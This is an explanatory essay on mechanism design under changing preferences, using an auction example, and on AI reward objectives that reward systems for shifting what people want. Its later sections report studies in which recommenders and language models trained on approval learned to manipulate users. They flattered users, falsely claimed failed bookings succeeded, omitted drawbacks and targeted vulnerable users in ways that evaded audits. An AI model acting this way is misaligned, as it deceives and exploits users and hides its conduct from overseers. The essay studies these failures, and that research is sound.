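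Ignoring discounting, giving Cara the boat for both months produces a total value of 50 + 100 = 150. Giving it to Dan for both produces 120, and giving them a month each produces 110, so the planner gives Cara both months. Without her, Dan would have had 60 each month, so she pays 60 each month and ends up 30 ahead. She gained the same 30 by overbidding, but now she gets it by reporting honestly, without having to predict anything about Dan. If the habit would raise her July value only to 65, her total would be 115, less than Dan's 120, and the planner would give Dan the boat for both months.

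Bergemann and Välimäki's main example is a licence that changes hands, where the winner of each round learns more about what the licence is worth to them. With two bidders, the winner pays the other's current expected value, as in an ordinary second-price auction. But the winner isn't always the bidder with the higher expected value, because it can be worthwhile to let the other bidder try the licence and learn its value. Cara isn't learning, since she knows in June that her value will go up, but the same mathematics covers her case. Pavan's *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a survey for the 2015 World Congress of the Econometric Society, lists habit formation and addiction alongside goods that people have to try. It also describes a model by Pavan and Daniel Fershtman in which values can fall, because people tire of partners they have already met.

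Bergemann and Välimäki call their guarantee periodic ex-post incentive compatibility. In every round, after any history, each participant does best by reporting their type honestly, whatever the others' current types are, as long as the others also report honestly.

Strategy-proofness requires honesty to be each bidder's best choice whatever the others plan to do. Suppose Dan values July at 60 but plans to bid 200 for it if Cara wins June. If Cara bids honestly, she pays 60 for June, fails to get July and loses 10 overall. Dan would lose 40 by doing this, so he probably won't, but the possibility is enough to show that the repeated auction isn't strategy-proof. In a single second-price auction, honesty would be Cara's best choice whatever Dan planned.

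"Periodic" means that the guarantee covers what participants know in the current round but not what they learn later. Suppose that if Cara has the boat in June, she is equally likely to form the habit and value July at 140 or to still value it at 50. Giving her June is then worth 50 in June and an average of 100 in July, when the boat goes to her if she values it at 140 and otherwise to Dan, who values it at 60. That is better than leaving it with Dan throughout. Cara pays 60 for June and expects to finish 30 ahead. If she doesn't form the habit, she loses 10 and would have done better by understating her interest.

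### Balanced payments and impulse responses

The dynamic pivot mechanism never pays out more than it collects, and it usually leaves the planner with money, which is a drawback for a club whose members would rather keep it among themselves. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) constructs a mechanism whose payments always add up to zero. Participants pay one another according to how each new report changes the others' expected payoffs.

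In the uncertain-habit example, suppose everyone knows that Dan values the boat at 60. Before Cara reports in July, he has an even chance of getting it, so his expected value is 30. If she reports the habit, his expected value falls to 0, so she pays him 30. If she reports no habit, it rises to 60, so he pays her 30. If she has the habit, honesty gives her 140 − 30 = 110, while denying it would give her 30. If she doesn't, honesty gives her 30, while pretending would give her 50 − 30 = 20. The payments average zero as long as she is honest.

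This mechanism doesn't guarantee that people will want to stay in it from one round to the next, as Pavan notes, whereas the dynamic pivot mechanism does. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, argues that it also makes strong assumptions about what people know, and that its good outcomes are fragile. In one setting Csóka describes, players can eliminate every efficient way of playing by repeatedly discarding any strategy that is never better than some other remaining strategy and sometimes worse. Csóka proposes another mechanism that needs weaker assumptions and resists collusion.

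The pivot and balanced mechanisms are both designed to maximize total value. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) studied the conditions that any honest mechanism must satisfy, including one that a seller designs for profit. Their central result, an envelope formula, gives the rate at which a participant's expected gain must rise with their current type. The formula's new element is the impulse response, which measures how much a small change in today's type changes a later type. For example, if a fraction γ of each month's value carries over to the next, the impulse response two months later is γ².

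Suppose that having the boat in June doubles Cara's value, whatever it is, so a June value of v becomes a July value of 2v. Her impulse response is then 2. If she has the boat in both months and nobody discounts the future, her gain must rise with v at a rate of

1 (for June) + 2 × 1 (for July) = 3.

To see why, compare Cara with someone whose June value is 51 instead of 50. She could claim 50, get the same months at the same price, and be better off than Cara by 1 in June and by 2 in July. To keep her honest, a mechanism must therefore leave her at least 3 better off than Cara. It can't leave her more than 3 better off, or Cara would claim 51. The dynamic pivot mechanism fits this pattern. It gives Cara the boat for both months whenever 3v exceeds 120, so she breaks even at v = 40 and gains 3 for each unit above that, for a total gain of 30 at her actual value of 50.

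A seller who wants profit sees these gains as a cost, and can use the formula to find which changes in the allocation would reduce it. When types depend on past outcomes, the seller can also influence the impulse response. For example, Cara's impulse response would have been 1 if the boat had gone to Dan in June. Pavan observes that most of the literature assumes types change independently of decisions, and that its conclusions can reverse when decisions affect types. In his income tax model with Miltos Makris, people become more productive by working. The best marginal tax rates can then fall over a person's career in settings where they would rise if productivity changed independently of work.

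### What the repair assumes

In these models the planner has to know the probabilities of different preference changes. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, point out that efficient dynamic mechanisms depend on the details of these probabilities, whereas a second-price auction needs no such information.

Honest reporting can stop being Cara's best policy if the planner has the wrong law for how her preferences change. Suppose the planner believes that rowing in June will double her value, but it will rise only to 65. If she honestly reports 50 in June, the planner gives her the boat and charges her 60. In July she pays 60 again for a month worth 65, so she loses 5 over the two months. She would have done better to report 30 in June, because the planner would then have expected only 30 + 60 = 90 from her and left the boat with Dan.

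In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) sketch how one might estimate such a law. They assume that different people can be in the same mental state, that people in the same state judge outcomes alike, and that everyone's state changes according to the same law. Given enough varied people, a researcher could then learn how Cara would change by watching others who took up rowing, though this depends on how much Cara resembles them.

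Bergemann and Välimäki's 2010 model also requires each person's type to develop separately. Dan may come to want the boat because he saw Cara win it, but her enthusiasm can't influence him. The basic model doesn't cover actions the planner can't see. For example, Cara might borrow a friend's boat in June and have already formed the habit by July. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) investigates which established results still hold when participants can take hidden actions and the mechanism itself generates new information.

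Participants must also foresee how their own preferences will change. Suppose Cara expects to value July at 50 whatever happens. When the planner offers her June for 60, she expects only a loss of 10, so she has a reason to understate her value and avoid the plan, even though it would have left her 30 ahead by her tastes at the time.

Lack of foresight can also make people too willing to take part. If the owner offers Cara June free, she accepts gladly. By July she has the habit, and the owner can charge her 99 a month for as long as it lasts. A contract like this can still pass a formal test of honesty. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), which studies loans to people who give too much weight to the present, requires that a mechanism reward honesty, but only after histories that the borrower believes possible. Cara does not believe she could come to value July at 100, so a test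 of this kind does not cover what happens to her under the contract once she does.

Finally, participants must be able to trust the designer's promises, and how much trust they need depends on what the designer wants. A planner who seeks the greatest total value has the same aim in July as in June, so under Bergemann and Välimäki's mechanism the planner needs to commit only to the current round's payments. An owner who seeks revenue has a reason to change the rules once Cara has the habit, perhaps by setting a minimum price of 99 for July. If Cara sees this coming, she expects to lose 10 in June and gain 1 in July, so she stays out. Dan then gets the boat for both months, even though Cara's two months would have been worth more in total. Pavan, Segal and Toikka avoid this problem by assuming the designer can commit to the whole mechanism in advance.

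### Later tastes at face value

Suppose the planner knows about the habit, keeps every promise and gives Cara both months, and Cara has foreseen everything. Whether she is better off still depends on which of her tastes we use to judge.

| Outcome | Cara's gain, by her tastes at the time | Cara's gain, by her June tastes | Dan's gain | Owner's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two auctions with honest bids: Dan has both months | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
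| Dynamic pivot mechanism: Cara has both months | 30 | −20 | 0 | 120 |

By her June tastes, Cara pays 120 for two months with the boat that are worth 100 to her. The planner has also taken the boat from someone who values those months at 120 and given it to Cara, who values them less. Even the guarantee that honest reporting is her best strategy fails by this standard, because she would have been 20 better off reporting a June value of 30.

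The mechanism gives the wants it has produced the same weight as the wants people already had. This matters more when an outcome includes something whose only effect is to change tastes. Suppose the planner could show Cara a film in June, at no cost, that would raise her July value from 100 to 1,000. The plan with the greatest total value would include the film. Cara would have the same boat for the same two months and pay the same 120, but her measured gain would rise from 30 to 930.

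Her June tastes aren't necessarily the right standard, though. If Cara had heard little music and came to love it through a season of concerts, few people would say the later concerts were worth only what she would have paid for them at the start. The problem is that the mechanism treats the concerts, the rowing and the film the same way.

### A larger type that never changes

One reply, in the spirit of Stigler and Becker, is that Cara's preferences never changed. Music is one of the main examples in their 1977 article. On their view, a person who listens to more and more music wants musical enjoyment no more than she did before. Her past listening has given her skill and experience, which they treat as a kind of capital, so each further hour produces more enjoyment. They treat heroin similarly, except that past use makes each dose less effective, so the user needs more to get the same effect.

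Applied to Cara, the reply replaces her changing type with a larger, fixed one. On this view, she has always valued either month alone at 50 and both together at 150, just as a pair of shoes can be worth more than twice as much to someone as a single shoe.

With this larger type, the owner can hold a single auction in June in which people bid for whole plans and the winner pays an amount equal to the loss she causes everyone else. Cara bids 50 for either month or 150 for both, and Dan bids 60 for either or 120 for both. Cara gets both months and pays 120. If nobody will learn anything new later, this auction is fully strategy-proof, without any assumption about Dan's honesty. The larger type can help even when people do learn things later, because a planner can include a person's habits in the description of her current state and apply Bergemann and Välimäki's mechanism to that state.

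But someone had to decide that both months together were worth 150. That figure values June by Cara's tastes in June and July by her tastes in July. There are other ways of valuing the same two months:

| Tastes used for both months | Value of both months to Cara | Who should have the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the time | 50 + 100 = 150 | Cara |
| Her June tastes | 50 + 50 = 100 | Dan |
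| Her July tastes, once she has the habit | 100 + 100 = 200 | Cara |

Each row is a fixed valuation of complete plans, and an auction for whole plans would be strategy-proof with any row that matches Cara's own ranking of the plans.

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider the same reply, which is to include the person's mental state in the model and use a single measure of reward that depends on it. They think this proposal can be read in two ways. It might mean judging each moment by the person's state at that moment, which is one controversial answer among several, and they argue that it can reward a system for influencing people. Or it might not specify which state to judge by, which leaves the question unanswered.

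They also prove that, for any rule that scores a complete history of what happened and how the person changed, one can build a model with a fixed reward that recommends the same behaviour. The model includes the whole history in the current state and gives all the reward at the end. Anyone can therefore restore fixed preferences after choosing a standard, so being able to do so is no argument for any particular standard.

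Stigler and Becker's defenders have a better argument, which appeals to Cara's own choice. When she overbid in June, she accepted a loss of 10 in order to become someone who would gain 40 in July. This suggests that she was content to count her July enjoyment in full, so a planner who does the same is following her judgment. The argument works well when people understand the change and choose it themselves, so it supports the standard in the first row for people like Cara but not for Vanberg's non-smoker, who would rather not acquire the taste. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about manipulation. People have views now about what should happen to them in states they are not in, and someone may strongly object to being manipulated later even if they would be happy at that point.

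A planner could ask about such views directly. In June, Cara would say how much she now thinks July would be worth if she had the habit. If she said 50, the planner would give the boat to Dan. But suppose she gets the habit anyway, from her friend's boat, and in July she reports that the month is worth 100 to her. The planner must then either hold her to an answer she no longer agrees with or ignore what she said in June. Bergemann and Välimäki's planner never faces this choice, because it always uses the latest report.

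### Reasons to hide what one wants

The designer can also use honest reports to decide what to do next. Economists have long studied the problem this creates, for fixed preferences, as the ratchet effect. In the Soviet Union, planners often raised a factory's target after a good year, so managers learned not to produce as much as they could. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole gave the problem its standard modern form in 1988, in a model where a regulator can't commit to future terms and a firm knows its own costs.

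A buyer can be in the same position as the factory manager. Suppose she values an item at 100 in each of two rounds, and the seller thinks her value might be either 100 or 60. The seller asks 80 in the first round. If she accepts, she gains 20, but the seller then knows her value and asks 100 in the second round, so she gains nothing more. If she refuses, the seller concludes that her value is 60 and asks 60 next, so she gains 40 and is better off refusing. To make her accept in the first round, the seller would have to lower the price to 60, but a buyer with the lower value would accept that too, so the seller would learn nothing.

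The problem is milder when types change by chance, as Bergemann and Välimäki note, citing work by Marco Battaglini, because what the seller learns today becomes less accurate over time. This helps little when the designer can influence the change. If Cara reveals that she forms habits easily, that information may be useful for years, and the designer can decide when to use it.

Cara's June report therefore exposes her to a new risk. To get the boat under the efficient plan, she has to tell the planner that a month of rowing would double her value. A revenue-seeking owner needs the same information to sell her June at 60 and then charge 99 for July. If she expects that, she does better to say she never forms habits, and the boat goes to Dan. The fix for repeated auctions relied on people reporting how they might change, and they have good reason to withhold this from a designer they don't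 trust.

Victims of the ordinary ratchet effect also know what has happened to them. A buyer who reveals that she values an item at 100 pays more for it later and wishes she had kept quiet. Cara, by contrast, has a new habit by July and thinks the boat is a bargain at 99. If a designer changes people's tastes as well as its prices, their later complaints will be weaker evidence of how much it has exploited their honesty.

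Recommender systems choose which videos, songs or posts a person sees, and their users already behave strategically. *Recommending to Strategic Users*, by Andreas Haupt, Chara Podimata and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023), reports an online survey which found that people choose content partly to influence what the system will recommend later. In the paper's model, users exaggerate whatever sets them apart from other groups. Someone with minority tastes may skip popular content that she would enjoy, because watching it could lead the system to treat her like everyone else.

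In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen and colleagues used a music player built for the study to test whether people change their behaviour to steer recommendations. They told some participants that the system mainly paid attention to "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it mainly paid attention to how long they listened. The first group used the buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they tried to steer recommendations in everyday life, and some said they ignored content they liked so that the system wouldn't show them too much of it.

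The experiment mainly shows that people respond to what they believe about the system, since pressing a button more often because it works is not dishonest. The survey answers are closer to Cara's problem because the respondents hide a real preference to protect themselves from how the system would use it. They may only want to avoid monotony, but someone who skips gossip videos she enjoys may also worry about how many she would want to watch after a month of them.

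If people do hide their tastes for that reason, they also distort the data a designer would use to estimate how preferences change. Suppose 40 of 100 users would form a habit after a month of gossip videos, and half of those 40 know this about themselves and skip the videos. Of the 80 who watch, 20 form the habit. The designer concludes that the videos are habit-forming for 25% of users, when the true figure is 40%.

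## What AI systems are rewarded for when preferences can change

An owner who gives Cara the boat free in June so that he can charge her 99 in July is following a plan, but an AI system could do the same thing without anyone planning it. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different behaviours and training strengthens those that get a higher score, called the reward. If the reward counts clicks or approval, and changing people's preferences increases either, training can strengthen behaviour that changes those preferences.

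### Making people easier to satisfy

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). Developers typically design content-selection algorithms to maximize the chance that a user clicks. Russell argues that making users' preferences more predictable can achieve this better than finding out what each user likes and supplying it. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and calls the claim "pretty bold and surprising".

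Suppose a news site's readers click only on articles they want to read at the time. The site can get a click from a moderate reader on 50 per cent of her visits, and from a committed partisan on 80 per cent. Showing the moderate reader partisan articles for twenty visits would turn her into a partisan, but during those visits she would click on only 30 per cent of the articles. The site would lose 4 clicks over the twenty visits and then gain 0.3 of a click per visit, so it would be ahead after another fourteen.

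The argument also applies to objectives other than clicks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. But a machine can satisfy more preferences either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want what is easy to provide. The objective needs to specify which preferences count, and Russell and four coauthors try to work out how in another paper.

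### A model in which rewards can change

That paper is *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, whose views on mental states came up in connection with Cara's boat. In it, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. In the standard model, a single reward function scores every step, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. The number of steps it adds up is its horizon. The extended model, a "dynamic reward" Markov decision process, has five parts:

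- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, θ, includes everything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

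A cognitive state corresponds to a type in a mechanism, and the AI system corresponds to a designer with influence. The same step can score differently under each cognitive state, including states the person isn't in at the time. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

They define a policy as influencing a person if it changes how the person's cognitive state develops, or the probabilities of different developments, compared with an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

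This definition of an incentive deliberately includes side effects. Suppose developers reward a music player for playing loudly, and loud music happens to change what listeners like. Under this definition, the reward creates an incentive for influence, even though the change in taste doesn't affect the score.

Inaction can also be hard to define. A news feed, for instance, has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

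### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
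| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

It is normatively ambiguous whether the system should show Bob conspiracy theories. It never should according to his natural preferences, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but it always should according to his influenced preferences.

One way to settle the matter is to score each step by Bob's cognitive state at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this, because their reward is usually engagement, and engagement comes from users as they are at that moment. Starting from Bob's natural state, the totals are:

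| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

The first step gives a reward of −100, and every later step gives a reward of 100. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob is better off with 800 than with 100 assumes that a point awarded by influenced Bob is worth the same as a point awarded by natural Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute. It also assumes that neither of them exaggerates. Real-time reward isn't strategy-proof between a person's present and future selves, because each can gain by exaggerating. If natural Bob knew that the horizon was ten steps, he could protect himself by scoring the first conspiracy theory at −1,000,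 which would lower the total for influence to −100. Influenced Bob could then raise it back to 800 by claiming 200 for each later step.

An AI system that maximizes real-time reward can also choose influence that every version of the person opposes. In another example, a person in their original state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states, but the influenced person scores both options 20 points higher, and inaction returns them to the original state. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. Like the film that raised Cara's valuation to 1,000, the influence raises the score without giving the person anything they want.

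Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons (Theorem 1). It covers a person with two possible sets of preferences, in a predictable world where a particular action permanently moves the person from the first set to the second. Suppose the highest long-run average reward possible after the change, judged by the new preferences, is greater than the highest possible without it, judged by the old ones. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the person's preferences.

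This is because the change loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain from it keeps recurring. If the change loses 1,000 once and then adds 1 per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 1,000 steps. The condition compares only the two averages, so it can hold however strongly the original person objects. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers whenever the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies.

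### Shorter planning horizons

Shortening the system's horizon to one or two steps keeps Bob's system from influencing him, but it also makes the system ignore harm that takes time to appear. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, a horizon long enough for clickbait to reduce the system's total reward might also be long enough for the system to learn that making users addicted increases it.

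Influence also doesn't always become steadily more or less attractive as the horizon grows. In one example constructed in the paper, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence has the higher total reward only when the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, so a developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent influence would instead make it the better-rewarded choice.

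Developers may also misjudge how short-sighted their system is. Suppose a video site's system recommends one video at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Those predictions include the effects of later recommendations, even though the system chooses only the next video. Carroll and colleagues show that if the site regularly retrains the system on the results of the system's own choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy a long-term planner would have chosen.

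### Eight objectives and how each fails

If changing the horizon doesn't reliably help, developers could change which preferences they use to score the system. Using the person's initial preferences seems safe, because the system gains nothing by changing preferences that will never be counted. Carroll and colleagues test this idea on a case adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

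Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy and he would come to hate it. He isn't pursuing poetry, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him there, although each further step as a poet scores −10 by his new preferences. The system changes his preferences by leading him into the life he initially wanted.

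Preserving a person's initial preferences can also be bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep him that way. If he stopped being one by chance, the system would make him one again, because it still uses the scores it learned at the start. Relearning his preferences at regular intervals might not help, since he would just repeat that he likes conspiracy theories.

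Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table applies when Bob starts in his natural state and his horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Influence him | Leave him alone | Rewards moving people into states that give high scores |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Influence him | Push him into poetry until the last step | Ignores every objection the person no longer holds |
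| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Locks in old preferences, or makes the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had under inaction | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Can't help people improve on their natural course, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at that step, using only policies that leave preferences on their natural course | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Rules out good influence, and often everything except inaction |
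| Myopic | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and serving the chosen set can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

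The final-reward objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people. Under this objective, influencing Bob is optimal even if there is only one step, because he will be a conspiracy theorist by the time he scores that step and will give it 100. Carroll and colleagues think the objective resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers after reading them. People may rate an answer highly because it is right or because it has persuaded them that it is.

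Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD themselves. It permits influence, but only if the influence is "unambiguously desirable". For a policy π and the inaction policy π₀, this means that

expected total of π, by R_θ ≥ expected total of π₀, by R_θ, for every reachable θ.

So every version of the person must judge the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by one version's standards without becoming worse by another's.

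In one of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future Taylor prefers the career they ended up in, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage Taylor towards either career, but doesn't determine which.

Bob's case has no such agreement. Natural Bob rates each conspiracy theory 110 below inaction, while influenced Bob rates it 200 above. Since a policy fails if either version objects, only inaction passes. The rule also becomes stricter as a system becomes more persuasive, because the more cognitive states the system can bring about, the more versions of the person have a veto. A system that could make people want anything could produce someone who objected to any given action.

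Inaction may be wrong in other cases with the same scores. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Once she is energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule based only on these scores must treat them the same way.

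A richer model could also include what Bob and Diana think about being influenced, which might distinguish the two cases. Someone would still have to decide how much those opinions should count, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could collect all the relevant information in practice.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

The theorem and the examples concern the best possible policy under a given objective, which a real system might never find. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three conditions that people often confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the system would learn it given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system actually does it. Russell's argument shows at most that an incentive is present.

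Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of when training reveals such an incentive. In each round, a learner can make an investment that lowers its reward by 0.5 in that round and raises it by 1 in the next. They trained the learner to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should never invest. Investing stands for any action that gives up reward now for better conditions later, such as showing a moderate reader partisan news.

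Ordinary training methods based on immediate reward almost never produced investment. Learners often did invest when Krueger and colleagues kept the same reward but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had invested earlier were already receiving the benefits when they were compared with the others, so they were more likely to be copied.

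Q-learning, which estimates how much each action earns, failed in three out of five runs without any such selection, settling on investing 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the learner mostly repeated its previous action, it usually invested just after having invested, and its estimates credited the new investment with the return on the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and used the service less if it bored them. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only if they were right more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that an incentive to change readers' interests may affect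 the behaviour of more capable systems but not weak ones.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to Russell's argument. Their simulated users chose less randomly when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. Users also tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see. One recommender maximized immediate engagement and another maximized long-term engagement.

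| Recommender | Engagement, by preferences at the time | Value of the same choices, by initial preferences | Value of the same choices, by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender got 31 per cent more engagement, but its users' choices had almost no value when judged by the preferences they started with. Those choices had negative value when judged by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, which the study uses as a stand-in for having no recommender. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less.

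In both simulations, the researchers made the users' preferences changeable. The 2022 paper also says that its setting was chosen so that a long-term system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting has this property. The results show that standard training can teach a system to influence users when doing so increases its reward and is easy to discover. They don't show how often real recommenders meet these conditions, and changing a real person's politics is presumably harder than changing a simulated user's preferences.

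### Language models trained on approval

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have more ways to influence people, because they can argue, reassure and leave things out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained several of them on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small and is now old. It had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of the new training, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

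- When users described a harmful desire, such as a wish to take drugs, and rewarded support for it, the model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.
- When a booking failed because of a technical error, it learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to try it.

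Only the last setting closely matches Russell's argument, because there the model steers undecided people towards a choice that makes their later ratings more favourable. That result depends on the assumption that users who made the harmful choice would enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. In the first two settings, the model tells people what they already want to hear, and in the third it mostly deceives them about a fact.

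In a later experiment in the setting about harmful desires, most users rewarded good advice, but a few vulnerable users were easily led and rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged only them. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

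Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps of conversation, which the theory suggests should strengthen the incentive to influence people. But harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make harmful behaviour more effective. So far, the evidence for this part of the theory comes mainly from the recommender simulations rather than language models.

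A system rewarded for approval can bring its answers closer to the user's opinions or bring the user's opinions closer to its answers. The first, called sycophancy, is better documented and may be easier to learn, because it works within a single reply. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five leading assistants were consistently sycophantic, and that the human ratings used in training tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. The 2026 paper suggests that this happens partly because the reward combines complaints that an answer is wrong with complaints that it is socially uncomfortable.

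Training can turn a mild bias in the ratings into a strong bias in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the model to earn more of this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose there are only two possible answers to a user's false claim, one agreeing and one correcting it, and that raters prefer the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time. In the standard version of the procedure, training changes the odds of agreement to

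new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that originally agreed with the false claim 20 per cent of the time would then agree about 94 per cent of the time, far more often than the raters themselves preferred it to.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research finding that language models often become more sycophantic when given context from earlier interactions, and that training them to be warm can have the same effect. Memory and personalization would also give a deployed system the kind of information that the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment used to identify vulnerable users.

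Feedback from real users has already had such an effect in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had not specifically tested for sycophancy before release, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. This is good evidence that an incentive created by user feedback can shape the behaviour of a deployed system, but OpenAI did not address in its explanation whether the flattery had changed what anyone wanted.

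## Experiments on whether AI systems change what people want

To find out whether a system has changed what people want, researchers have to compare people who used it with similar people who didn't, and the answer depends on what they measure. A belief is what someone takes to be true, such as whether a painting is a copy. An attitude is how far someone agrees with a statement or likes a candidate, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A choice is what someone picks from a menu, and a valuation is the most they would pay or the least they would accept. In an auction, a person's type is their valuation, so a change in valuation is a change in type. Changes in choices and attitudes suggest a change in type less directly, and a person's beliefs may change without changing their tastes.

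### Measuring a valuation truthfully

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a way to measure valuations. A shopper names the most she would pay for a mug, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps her money. The random price takes the place of the rival's bid in a second-price auction, so naming her true maximum is best for the same reason. The procedure also works for sellers, who name the least they would accept.

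The penalty for a wrong answer is small, however. If every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely, stating a value that is m dollars too high or too low costs the shopper m²/20 on average, which is 20 cents for an error of $2 and about a cent for an error of 50 cents. The procedure also depends on her knowing what the mug is worth to her. If her stated value rises, the mug may have become worth more to her, or she may have been unsure and settled on a number she happened to have seen.

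### Irrelevant numbers

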